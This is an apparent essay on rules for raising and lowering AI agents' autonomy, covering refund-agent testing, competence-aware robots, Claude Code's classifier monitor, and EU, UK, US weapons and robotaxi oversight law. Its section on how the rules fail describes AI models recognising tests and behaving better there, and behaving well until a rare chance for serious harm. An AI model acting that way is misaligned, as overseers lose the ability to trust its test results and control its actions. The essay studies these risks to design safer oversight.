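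Where a catastrophe is possible, the case for letting a system act has to rest mainly on limits to the damage it can do. If a payment agent's bank account allows no more than $500 of transfers a day, the agent cannot lose $1 million overnight, however it fails. Engineers can test that limit directly. In a car, a verified backup system partly serves the same purpose, and it gives an assessor a better reason to be confident in advance than the absence of a disaster so far.

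## Rules for raising and lowering autonomy

A company should decide what different results would permit a system to do before those results arrive, because people who want to deploy a system can usually find a reason to read a doubtful result in its favour. Promotion means giving a system more authority over a task, and demotion means taking some away.

### A procedure for promotion and demotion

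Recent designs for AI agents share most of the following steps:

1. Define one task, the conditions in which the system may do it, and the most damage it could do in a day.
2. Start the system in shadow operation, where it records what it would do while people do the job, or under approval, where a person confirms each action.
3. Set the highest acceptable error rate, and a test that a system above that rate would probably fail.
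4. Run the test on real cases.
5. If the system passes, have a named person authorise the promotion, for that task and those conditions only.
6. Keep checking a random sample of the system's actions.
7. Demote the system automatically when a trigger set beforehand occurs, and make it pass the test again before it regains its authority.

Shadow operation gives cleaner evidence of a system's performance than approval does, because the person decides without seeing the machine's answer, so automation bias cannot make the two agree. Under approval, a low correction rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewer has stopped checking. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, acknowledge this weakness in their own procedure and recommend testing reviewers with planted errors.

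Weber and Taneja's rule for promotion has four conditions. Reviewers must have corrected a smaller share of outputs than three test periods earlier, that share must be below a fixed limit, any automatic quality score must be high enough, and a person must authorise the change. Taken literally, the first condition bars an agent that needed no corrections from the start, since it cannot improve on zero. A limit on the error rate seems sufficient without this condition. Weber and Taneja tested their quality scoring on a few dozen prompts, but did not test whether agents promoted under the rule perform well afterwards.

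Step 5 keeps each task's autonomy level separate. Under *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a sales agent could decide by itself whether a customer is worth pursuing while its contract negotiation stayed in shadow mode, even during the same call. The agent cannot edit the file that records its level.

### A worked example

An online shop wants an AI agent to pay refunds of up to $50 without asking anyone. The agent must pass any refusal to a person, so the main error it can make alone is paying a refund the shop's policy does not allow. The shop pays 200 of these refunds a day, worth $30 on average. It caps the agent at 250 payments a day, so even a complete failure could cost at most $12,500 a day.

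Staff take a minute to check a refund and cost $30 an hour, so checking all 200 refunds costs $100 a day. If the agent paid refunds alone and staff audited 50 of them, checking would cost $25, a saving of $75. With an error rate of 1%, the agent would make two wrong payments a day and lose $60, which is less than the saving. The shop therefore sets its error limit at 1%.

The agent works in shadow for four weeks, and the shop compares its decisions with those of staff on 1,000 refunds. The agent passes if it makes at most four errors. By the same method as the 3/*n* bound, four errors in 1,000 support an error rate below about 0.9% with 95% confidence. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 3% chance of passing, compared with about 95% for an agent with a true error rate of 0.2%.

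Suppose the agent passes and a manager promotes it. The shop then applies these rules:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Two errors in the latest 200 audited payments | Warn the staff who would take over |
| Four errors in the latest 200 audited payments | Agent stops paying and returns to shadow |
| One payment above $50 or to the wrong person | Agent stops at once |
| New model version or new refund policy | Agent returns to shadow |

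If the true error rate stays at 0.2%, four errors in 200 audits will occur by chance only about once every three or four years. If the rate jumps to 5%, the fourth error will turn up after about 80 audits, in less than two days.

The last rule is stricter than some proposals. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, demotes an agent after a model upgrade only if the upgrade pushes an error measure past its limit. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which covers agents that repair computer networks, counts failures separately for each category of incident, so an agent can lose authority over one kind of fault and keep it for the rest. In its design, repeated human overrides also trigger a review.

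### Why demotion should be faster

In the refund example, each day of delay costs $75 when promoting a good agent and $300 when demoting an agent with a 5% error rate. If the shop required 1,000 audits before a demotion, as it did before the promotion, it would wait 20 days and lose about $6,000. The four-error trigger limits the loss to about $500. The difference is larger still where an error can injure someone. Where errors do little damage and are easy to reverse but reviewers are scarce, a needless demotion may do more harm than a late one, so the shop could use a slower trigger.

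The two decisions also need different thresholds. Suppose the shop used a single limit of 1% for both, checked over 200 payments at a time. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would exceed the limit by chance in about one batch out of three, and would usually regain its authority after the next. With separate thresholds, the same agent would probably lose its authority within a few weeks. It would then have only a 3% chance of passing each new test, so it would mostly stay demoted, which is safer for a borderline system.

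A rule that lowers autonomy only after a sudden drop can miss a slow decline. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, simulated an agent with six levels of authority and a score that combined trust, stability and risk. The agent rose one level after three consecutive scores clearly above a boundary, and fell at once if the score dropped by more than 0.1 in a single step. When the score collapsed suddenly, the agent held more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of the 20 steps before recovery began. When the same decline took 10 or 20 steps, no single drop was large enough to trigger the rule, so the agent never lost authority and held too much for about 16 to 18 steps. Under a slower rule that compared the score with a boundary, the agent held too much authority for about 10 steps.

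Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of trigger but have not tested the combination. The refund rules already do something similar, because one serious error stops the agent immediately and small errors that add up stop it within days.

Demotion also creates work for people. The shop's staff audit 50 payments a day while the agent has authority, and would have to decide 200 refunds a day if it lost that authority. If ten agents share a model and a faulty update demotes them all, staff would have to decide 2,000 refunds a day, which is about 33 hours of work. If the error rate has jumped to 5%, the warning after two errors gives staff most of a day to prepare. The shop can let refunds wait overnight with little harm to customers. A driving system that loses its authority during a trip cannot wait for a person, so it has to rely on its automatic fallback.

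### Competence-aware systems

The refund rules set one level for a whole task, but a delivery robot may need a different level at each road crossing. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, designed an algorithm that learns the best level for each situation from the way a person responds. It works with these elements:

- **States.** A state is the robot's situation, such as a crossing with light traffic, together with the autonomy level it has just used.
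- **Actions.** Each choice combines something to do, such as crossing, with a level at which to do it.
- **Levels.** At level 0 a person does the job. At level 1 the robot asks for approval first. At level 2 it acts while a person watches and can override it. At level 3 it acts alone.
- **Feedback.** The person approves or refuses at level 1, and overrides or stays silent at level 2.
- **Costs.** The total includes the cost of the action itself and the burden on the person.

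People also give the robot a list of the levels it may use for each action in each state. The robot then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose the permitted action and level with the lowest expected total cost of reaching the goal.
2. Act, and record how the person responds.
3. Update the estimated chance of each response in that situation.
4. If a neighbouring level that is not on the list might be cheaper, ask the person for permission to try it.

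The robot stops exploring when more feedback would no longer change its choices. Basich and colleagues define its competence in a situation as the autonomy level with the lowest expected cost, given perfect knowledge of how the person would respond, so competence depends on both the robot and the person. A capable robot with a distrustful supervisor has low competence, because frequent overrides raise the expected cost of high autonomy.

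The costs in a later simulation of a self-driving car, from Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, show how the choice works. Human control costs 10, asking costs 2, supervision costs 1 and acting alone costs nothing extra. A refusal adds 3 and an override adds 10. If *p* is the chance that the person objects to a manoeuvre, then the human part of the cost is:

asking first = 2 + 3*p*

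acting under supervision = 1 + 10*p*

Supervision has the lower expected loss when *p* is below 1/7, or about 14%. Above that, the car should ask, provided that it has a low-loss alternative if refused, such as waiting for a gap in the traffic. If the only alternative is to hand over to the person, a refusal adds another 10 to the loss, and asking is never the better option.

Acting alone requires no human effort, so a car that expects its manoeuvre to succeed will always choose to act alone. The list of permitted levels prevents this, and the car cannot extend the list without a person's agreement. The method's safety therefore depends heavily on that person's judgement.

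### Simulated robots and simulated people

In the 2020 experiments, a simulated robot delivered packages across a campus with busy crossings and coloured doors, only some of which it could open. The colours meant different things in different buildings, so the robot had to learn their meanings from feedback. At first it could use only levels 0 and 1 at these obstacles. On its first delivery it asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By delivery 150 on the same route, it performed 87.5% of its actions alone and left the rest to a person. By then it had used about 275 responses to learn the best level for nearly every situation it could still meet. With a random route each time, it needed about 450 deliveries and 375 responses to do the same across the whole campus.

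In a second simulation, a car pulled into the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle. The car learned the best level of autonomy in almost 90% of situations from fewer than 60 responses. It had little or no experience in the remaining situations, which is a concern if those rare situations are also dangerous.

The method assumes that the person responds consistently. Basich and colleagues proved that the robot will eventually find the best level for every situation if it keeps meeting them all, the person's responses follow fixed probabilities, and the person permits each level on the way there. The 2022 paper tested the assumption with simulated supervisors whose consistency ranged from 80% to 100%, and with one who began at 60% and improved with each trip. With every supervisor, the car reached the best level in all the situations it could encounter, but the one who stayed at 80% had to give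 roughly twice as many responses as the more consistent ones.

Real supervisors may also respond to things that the robot's model leaves out. If a robot can push doors but not pull them, and cannot tell which is which, correct feedback will seem random. In one of the simulations, a cautious supervisor took control in bad weather, and a car without weather in its model learned to leave much of the driving to the person, even on clear days. Basich and colleagues added a method that searches the car's other data for features that explain the feedback, which largely solved the problem in simulation. Their early tests on a prototype vehicle suggested that missing features are hard to avoid on real roads.

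A more serious problem is that feedback can be consistent and still wrong. If a supervisor approved everything out of habit, the algorithm would learn that this person never objects and ask for permission to act alone, which the supervisor would probably grant. The simulated supervisors were programs that made random mistakes, so the experiments did not test what happens when a supervisor stops checking the robot's actions. An operator could guard against this by planting errors to test the supervisor and by checking the results of the robot's actions as well as the supervisor's responses.

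### Calibrated trust or habit

Users of most AI agents today change the level of autonomy themselves, without a formal test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how this happens in Claude Code. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), compared with 5% among users with about 10 sessions.

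Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch for trouble. That would be calibrated trust in Lee and See's sense, and some of Anthropic's internal data support this reading. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks set by Anthropic's staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

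But habit would produce a similar pattern. People who approve every step can refuse a bad one and have little need to interrupt, so interruptions will almost certainly rise when they switch to auto-approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of turns. The most common reason for interrupting is to supply missing context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of those corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories do not show how many.

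Approval was also the default at the time, so some users may have switched to the setting they had wanted all along. People who reach 750 sessions probably liked the agent from the start, so the difference between new and experienced users may exaggerate how much any one person's trust grows.

Data from Anthropic's other customers are harder to reconcile with calibrated trust. People were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex. If agents make more errors on complex tasks, people are least involved in the tasks that most need checking. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users take on more of the complex work. Both explanations are plausible, but neither shows that users' trust is justified. Anthropic also reports that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some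 point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which suggests that many simply wanted fewer prompts.

The pattern probably reflects both calibrated trust and habit. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know whether users interrupt harmful actions more often than harmless ones, and whether they return to manual approval after the agent makes a serious mistake.

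### Demotion in Claude Code and the Singapore recommendation

Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This demotion rule is automatic and easy to understand, and three consecutive blocks are a reasonable sign that the agent is pursuing something it shouldn't. The limit of 20 is cruder because it doesn't depend on how many actions the agent has attempted. Twenty blocks in 100 actions suggest a serious problem, while 20 in 5,000 may be false alarms.

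Only blocked actions count towards either limit, so a dangerous action that the classifier misses brings the agent no closer to demotion. The rule also returns control to a person, and in Anthropic's test people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did. People may do better after a series of blocked actions, because they have a reason to expect trouble, but the published test did not measure this.

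An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a consensus report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The companion report on agents recommends that developers decide when to relax approval requirements based on an agent's demonstrated performance, rather than granting autonomy by default. It also recommends matching the degree of oversight to each action's risk and reversibility.

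In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode, already the default in Claude Code, would become the default in most of its Claude apps too. This only partly fits the Singapore recommendation. Anthropic tested the classifier extensively, but the agent starts with this freedom in each new user's files before it has any track record there. Manual approval by default did worse in Anthropic's test. A compromise would be to use auto mode for ordinary changes from the start but require a track record on a project before the agent may touch that project's live systems.

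### How the rules can fail

Good results on easy cases can hide failures on hard ones. Suppose only three of the 1,000 refunds in the shop's test were attempts at fraud. An agent could pay all three and still pass the test, and fraudsters would soon notice. The shop should therefore test fraud detection separately. If it plants 30 fraudulent requests and the agent catches them all, the 3/*n* bound supports a miss rate below 10%. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly distinguishes routine tasks, for which agents can hold standing permissions, from high-stakes ones, for which permissions should adapt to the risk.

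An AI model may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. The shop can make tests harder to recognise by using live requests in the shadow phase, and by choosing which payments to audit only after the agent has made them. A noticeable rise in the error rate after promotion is a reason to demote the agent, whatever the cause. These measures would not expose an agent that behaved well until it had a rare opportunity to do serious harm, which is why the shop also has a daily payment cap.

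Companies have strong commercial reasons to promote their systems to higher autonomy. Among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. A rule that never promoted a system would lose these benefits. But a company may keep testing until it gets the result it wants. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 3% chance of passing the refund test on a single attempt, but about a 26% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The shop should record every attempt and require a longer test after each failure.

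It also helps to separate the people who judge the evidence from those who gain from the promotion. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* bars an agent from certifying its own evidence and recommends sources such as protected logs and hidden tests. The same principle could bar a sales manager from approving the promotion. Automatic demotion also protects against bias, because anyone who wants to keep a failing agent running must openly overrule the trigger.

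People lose their skills while the system does the work, as Bainbridge warned. After a year of auditing, the shop's staff may be slow to decide refunds by themselves, and new employees may never have done it. The shop could have staff decide ten random refunds a day without seeing the agent's answer. This would cost about $5 a day, keep staff in practice and give the shop new decisions to compare with the agent's. If an organisation no longer has anyone who can do the job, demoting the system means stopping the service, and the organisation should consider this when it decides whether to promote the system.

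## What the law requires and who is held responsible

A company can write its own rules for raising or lowering a system's level of autonomy, but the law may also set conditions for the people who oversee it. Legal tests for human oversight are worded similarly but require quite different things of those people.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current wording. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable an overseer to:

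- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

This list covers most of the knowledge and power that Sterz and colleagues think an overseer needs, but it does not mention time. A reviewer with 15 seconds per case could formally have all five abilities and still be unable to use them. The article requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A court might interpret this as requiring enough time for review, but the article does not settle the question.

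The duty concerning automation bias is probably the weakest of the five. Skitka's student participants still followed many wrong instructions after learning about the bias, so an overseer can be aware of it and still have it.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. The benefit shrinks if both see the same high confidence score first. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for police, border control, migration and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match does the most harm.

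### Providers and deployers

The AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

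The provider of a hiring tool might supply a clear display and a way to reverse each rejection, while the employer decides how many applications a recruiter handles in an hour. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It does not define "support", which could include a manageable workload. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often assume an organisational chart proves oversight. Such a chart does not show whether the person assigned to oversee the system is able to do so.

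Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The provider or the deployer pays them, not the employee who failed to notice an error.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but were postponed by an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force six days before that date, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, they start on 2 August 2028. Until the duties start, nobody will know how strictly regulators interpret "effectively". The Act also exempts military systems and applies to cars only through separate vehicle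 rules, so Article 14 does not directly govern weapons or robotaxis.

### Meaningful human involvement in UK data law

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's rules on automated decisions have applied in full since 5 February 2026. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. An organisation can therefore decide without a human reviewer if it offers these safeguards, though tighter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records. It can also avoid the safeguards by showing that a person was meaningfully involved, which gives it a reason to exaggerate what its reviewers do.

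*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what counts as human involvement in a decision. Under the guidance, the reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. Designing the system does not count, and neither do occasional spot checks, because no human was involved in the unchecked decisions. The organisation should also keep a record of what the reviewer did.

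The legal test conflicts with some of the better methods of oversight. A filter that sends the most doubtful 1% of cases to a person can prevent more harm than a tired reviewer who sees them all, but the other 99% remain solely automated. The test is therefore a poor guide to which arrangement makes fewer mistakes. The law does allow such a filter as long as the people affected get the required safeguards, which seems a reasonable compromise.

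The ICO has also looked at how employers apply the test. Most of those it contacted believed that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO concluded in *Meaningful human involvement* that many were in fact making solely automated ones. In its case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores but only glances at the red candidates before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicks on each one.

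The manager's workload helps explain this. Reviewing 600 red candidates for three minutes each would take 30 hours, so an employer who allows only an afternoon has in effect decided that nobody will review most of them.

The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence them. Both the recruiter who glances at red candidates and one who never looks at them would pass that test.

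### Appropriate human judgment over weapons

The US Department of Defense sets its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

The directive permits autonomous weapons that pass review and does not require a person to approve each strike. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and that this judgment covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

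Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy any air-defence radar it finds in a 10-kilometre square over the next hour. The commander has exercised judgment by choosing the type of target, the area and the time. If the weapon finds three radars, it can attack all three without a person approving each attack.

Meaningful human control, as Article 36 first described it, would require a person to know the context of each attack and take a positive step to start it. The version based on tracking and tracing could allow the commander to decide in advance, but only if the weapon responded to the commander's reasons, for example by holding fire when an ambulance parked beside a radar. The directive requires less than either. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits the commander intended, or else stop or ask for further input, but it need not recognise every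 reason the commander would have for calling off an attack.

The directive sets stricter requirements for testing the machine. A weapon must work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and it must be tested again if its operating state changes. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The directive exempts from the review some supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Patriot batteries do a similar job, and in 2003 their crews relied on mistaken warnings from their computers.

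This policy may be changing. A presidential memorandum in June 2026 told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered policy updates (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for an update because people still do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

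The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the English version of the Bloomberg story, reports that the document describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then be on the loop instead of in the loop. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. If so, current practice is stricter than the directive requires, and the Pentagon could relax that practice without breaking its own rules.

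### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026 they agreed that a group of government experts should spend two years developing an international instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026).

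About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A News also reports that a month earlier, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

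That majority cannot decide the matter, because the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. The mandate is still a step forward, since the experts now have an instrument to draft. But the countries that most want to keep their freedom to use these weapons can delay or weaken that instrument, and no treaty dedicated to autonomous weapons is in force.

### Rules for remote robotaxi staff

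California adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. They set licence qualifications for remote drivers and remote assistants, and permit and training requirements, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

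Since the same date, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a car appears to break a traffic law. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). If the Austin car had passed the school bus in California under these rules, an officer could have sent the company a notice without first finding out what the agent in Michigan had answered.

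California still expects test drivers to monitor the road, the vehicle's performance and the automated system, and to be able to take over immediately, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. As Bainbridge warned, few people can monitor a system this closely for long. The state no longer requires companies to report every disengagement, because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report takeovers only when a fault stopped the system from driving reliably.

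Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a technical supervisor, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. The vehicle must alert the supervisor early enough for a response, and it must reach a minimal risk condition on its own if the radio link fails. The supervisor has to respond to the vehicle's signals but does not have to watch it continuously. A person can realistically do this job, but as with Waymo's remote assistance, the supervisor receives no signal when the car misreads a situation with high confidence. Since December 2025, a separate ordinance has allowed remote driving in approved areas on a trial basis.

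In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require a licensed operator for any journey without a responsible person in the vehicle. The operator, normally a company, must take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The government plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The code of practice for trials calls for a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is ready and able to take control.

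### Markey's and Wansley's proposals

The United States has no federal standards for remote robotaxi staff. In March 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill to regulate where these staff work, their qualifications, acceptable latency and company reporting. There is no public sign that he has done so. A narrower bill from Representative Kevin Mullin would set national standards to keep robotaxis out of the way of emergency workers, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

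Matthew Wansley, a professor at the Cardozo School of Law, thinks regulators should look for unreasonable risks before they cause harm but let companies choose how to manage them. In an abstract reproduced in *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (Solum, 2026), he proposes adversarial audits, emergency simulations and emergency geofencing.

In an adversarial audit, an auditor might send remote agents a planted video of a school bus whose stop arm is partly hidden, and count how many answer correctly. In an emergency simulation, the auditor could send a company 600 requests for help within a minute, along with calls to its emergency hotline, and measure the longest wait. Either test would produce the kind of figures that companies withheld from Markey and from San Francisco's supervisors.

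California already has emergency geofencing, which lets officials close an area to robotaxis electronically. Once an official sends a geofencing message, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. This would probably have kept more cars from driving into the area around the San Francisco substation fire. It would have helped less with cars already stuck there, because a car waiting for an agent's answer may be unable to leave.

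Wansley's first two measures fit the evidence on remote assistance better than fixed standards for staff do. Agents take seconds to answer, so a limit on network delay would make little difference to their advice. Requiring agents to work in the United States would not have prevented the wrong answer in Austin, because the agent who gave it was already working there. Markey's reporting requirements would still be valuable, and regulators could use audit findings to set minimum standards later.

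### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls this person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that an operator who had limited control over a failure can similarly absorb the moral and legal blame for it, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

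One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Many accounts blamed the crew. Elish points out that after years of flying with automation, the pilots had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, and that they had to take over when it was hardest.

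The concept combines two claims: that the person had little control, and that blaming them shields others. Either can be true without the other.

### The Tempe prosecution

The Tempe crash is the best-known test of Elish's idea on the road. In March 2019, an Arizona county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She did not explain her reasoning in detail, so it is unclear whether the evidence or the law prevented charges. In August 2020, a grand jury charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

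The operator had a brake pedal and a steering wheel, Uber's policy banned phone use, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would have had time to respond. The claim that she had little control therefore fits the facts poorly. Her lawyers argued, however, that the television show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at work messages on a second phone. If they were right, her job helped to distract her. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided the question.

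The claim that blaming the safety driver shielded others fits the Uber crash better, though not completely. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and Arizona's lax oversight as contributing factors, but only the driver faced a criminal charge. Uber did face consequences, since it settled with members of the victim's family and Arizona suspended the company's tests. But no court examined its decisions to switch off the car's factory braking and remove the second operator.

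The Tempe crash is therefore partly a case of a moral crumple zone, since the safety driver did deserve some blame. But the prosecution gave a misleading picture of the crash because it dealt with the driver's inattention that evening and left out the earlier decisions that made such inattention likely and dangerous.

### Individual and organisational duties

There is a good case for giving individual overseers some duties. An overseer who can prevent a death but chooses to watch television has wronged the victim, whatever the employer did. Personal responsibility may also discourage deliberate misconduct, such as using a phone or turning up drunk. If only companies were liable, some might treat damages as a running cost.

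Punishment works best on deliberate choices, and people don't choose to lose attention. A safety driver who fears prison will probably put the phone away, but will still find it hard to stay alert through the fiftieth uneventful lap. The organisation, by contrast, makes most of its decisions about oversight deliberately and with time to think, including the length of the shift, the number of cases per hour, the design of the alarm and the number of people on duty.

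Economists who study law often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. In Tempe, Uber already had a camera pointed at the driver's seat. Reviewing a few minutes of each operator's recordings would have cost little and probably exposed the problem before the crash. An individual operator could not have switched the factory braking back on or hired a second person.

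Accident researchers use a substitution test to help separate the two kinds of fault. They ask whether a similarly trained person in the same position would probably have made the same error. If so, punishing the individual will not prevent the next accident. The manager who glanced at 600 red candidates in an afternoon would pass this test, because almost anyone with that workload would do the same. The Tempe driver is a harder case, because Uber had caught other operators breaking its phone policy but had not caught most of its operators doing so.

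The organisation should therefore bear the stronger duty, and an overseer should be personally liable only for failures they had the time, information and power to avoid. Recent law mostly follows this approach. The AI Act fines providers and deployers, and California sends its notices to manufacturers. Once the UK scheme applies, a person who switches on an approved self-driving feature will generally be immune from prosecution for how the car drives. Smith told US senators that "the companies that develop and deploy AVs are the drivers", according to CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars*.

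Corporate liability has a weakness too. A company can respond by writing more procedures, which protect it in court but do not help the person at the screen. Whether companies do this depends on what evidence the law accepts.

### Proof that oversight works

Most of these rules require some evidence about the machine. They require much less about whether the overseer prevents harm.

| Rule | Evidence about the machine | Evidence about the overseer |
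|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Testing and technical documentation | The provider's assessment of its oversight measures; the deployer's choice of competent staff |
| UK data law | None specific to this test | Draft guidance asks for a record of what the person did |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Realistic tests, and senior review for most autonomous weapons | Training and an interface that operators can understand |
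| California robotaxi rules | Test miles and a safety case | Staff qualifications and a 30-second response to emergency workers |
| German autonomous driving law | Official approval of the vehicle and its operating area | Qualifications and a working link to the vehicle |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act, not yet fully in force | A test of whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | A licence for the operator |

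None of these rules requires an organisation to measure how many of the system's errors its overseers catch. The AI Act comes closest, because a provider may need more than a description of the controls to show that people can oversee its system "effectively". California's 30-second limit for answering a call is the clearest measurable standard, but it doesn't cover whether the person who answers then gets the car out of the way. The California DMV asks companies to describe in their safety case how their evidence supports their claims, but doesn't ask them to submit all of that evidence.

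The UK recruitment cases show why records are weak proof of meaningful human review. A log of the manager's clicks would show a human decision for every candidate, including those the manager barely looked at. The employer could test the review by hiding 20 strong applications among the red ones and counting how many the manager accepted, though this would probably show that the review did not work.
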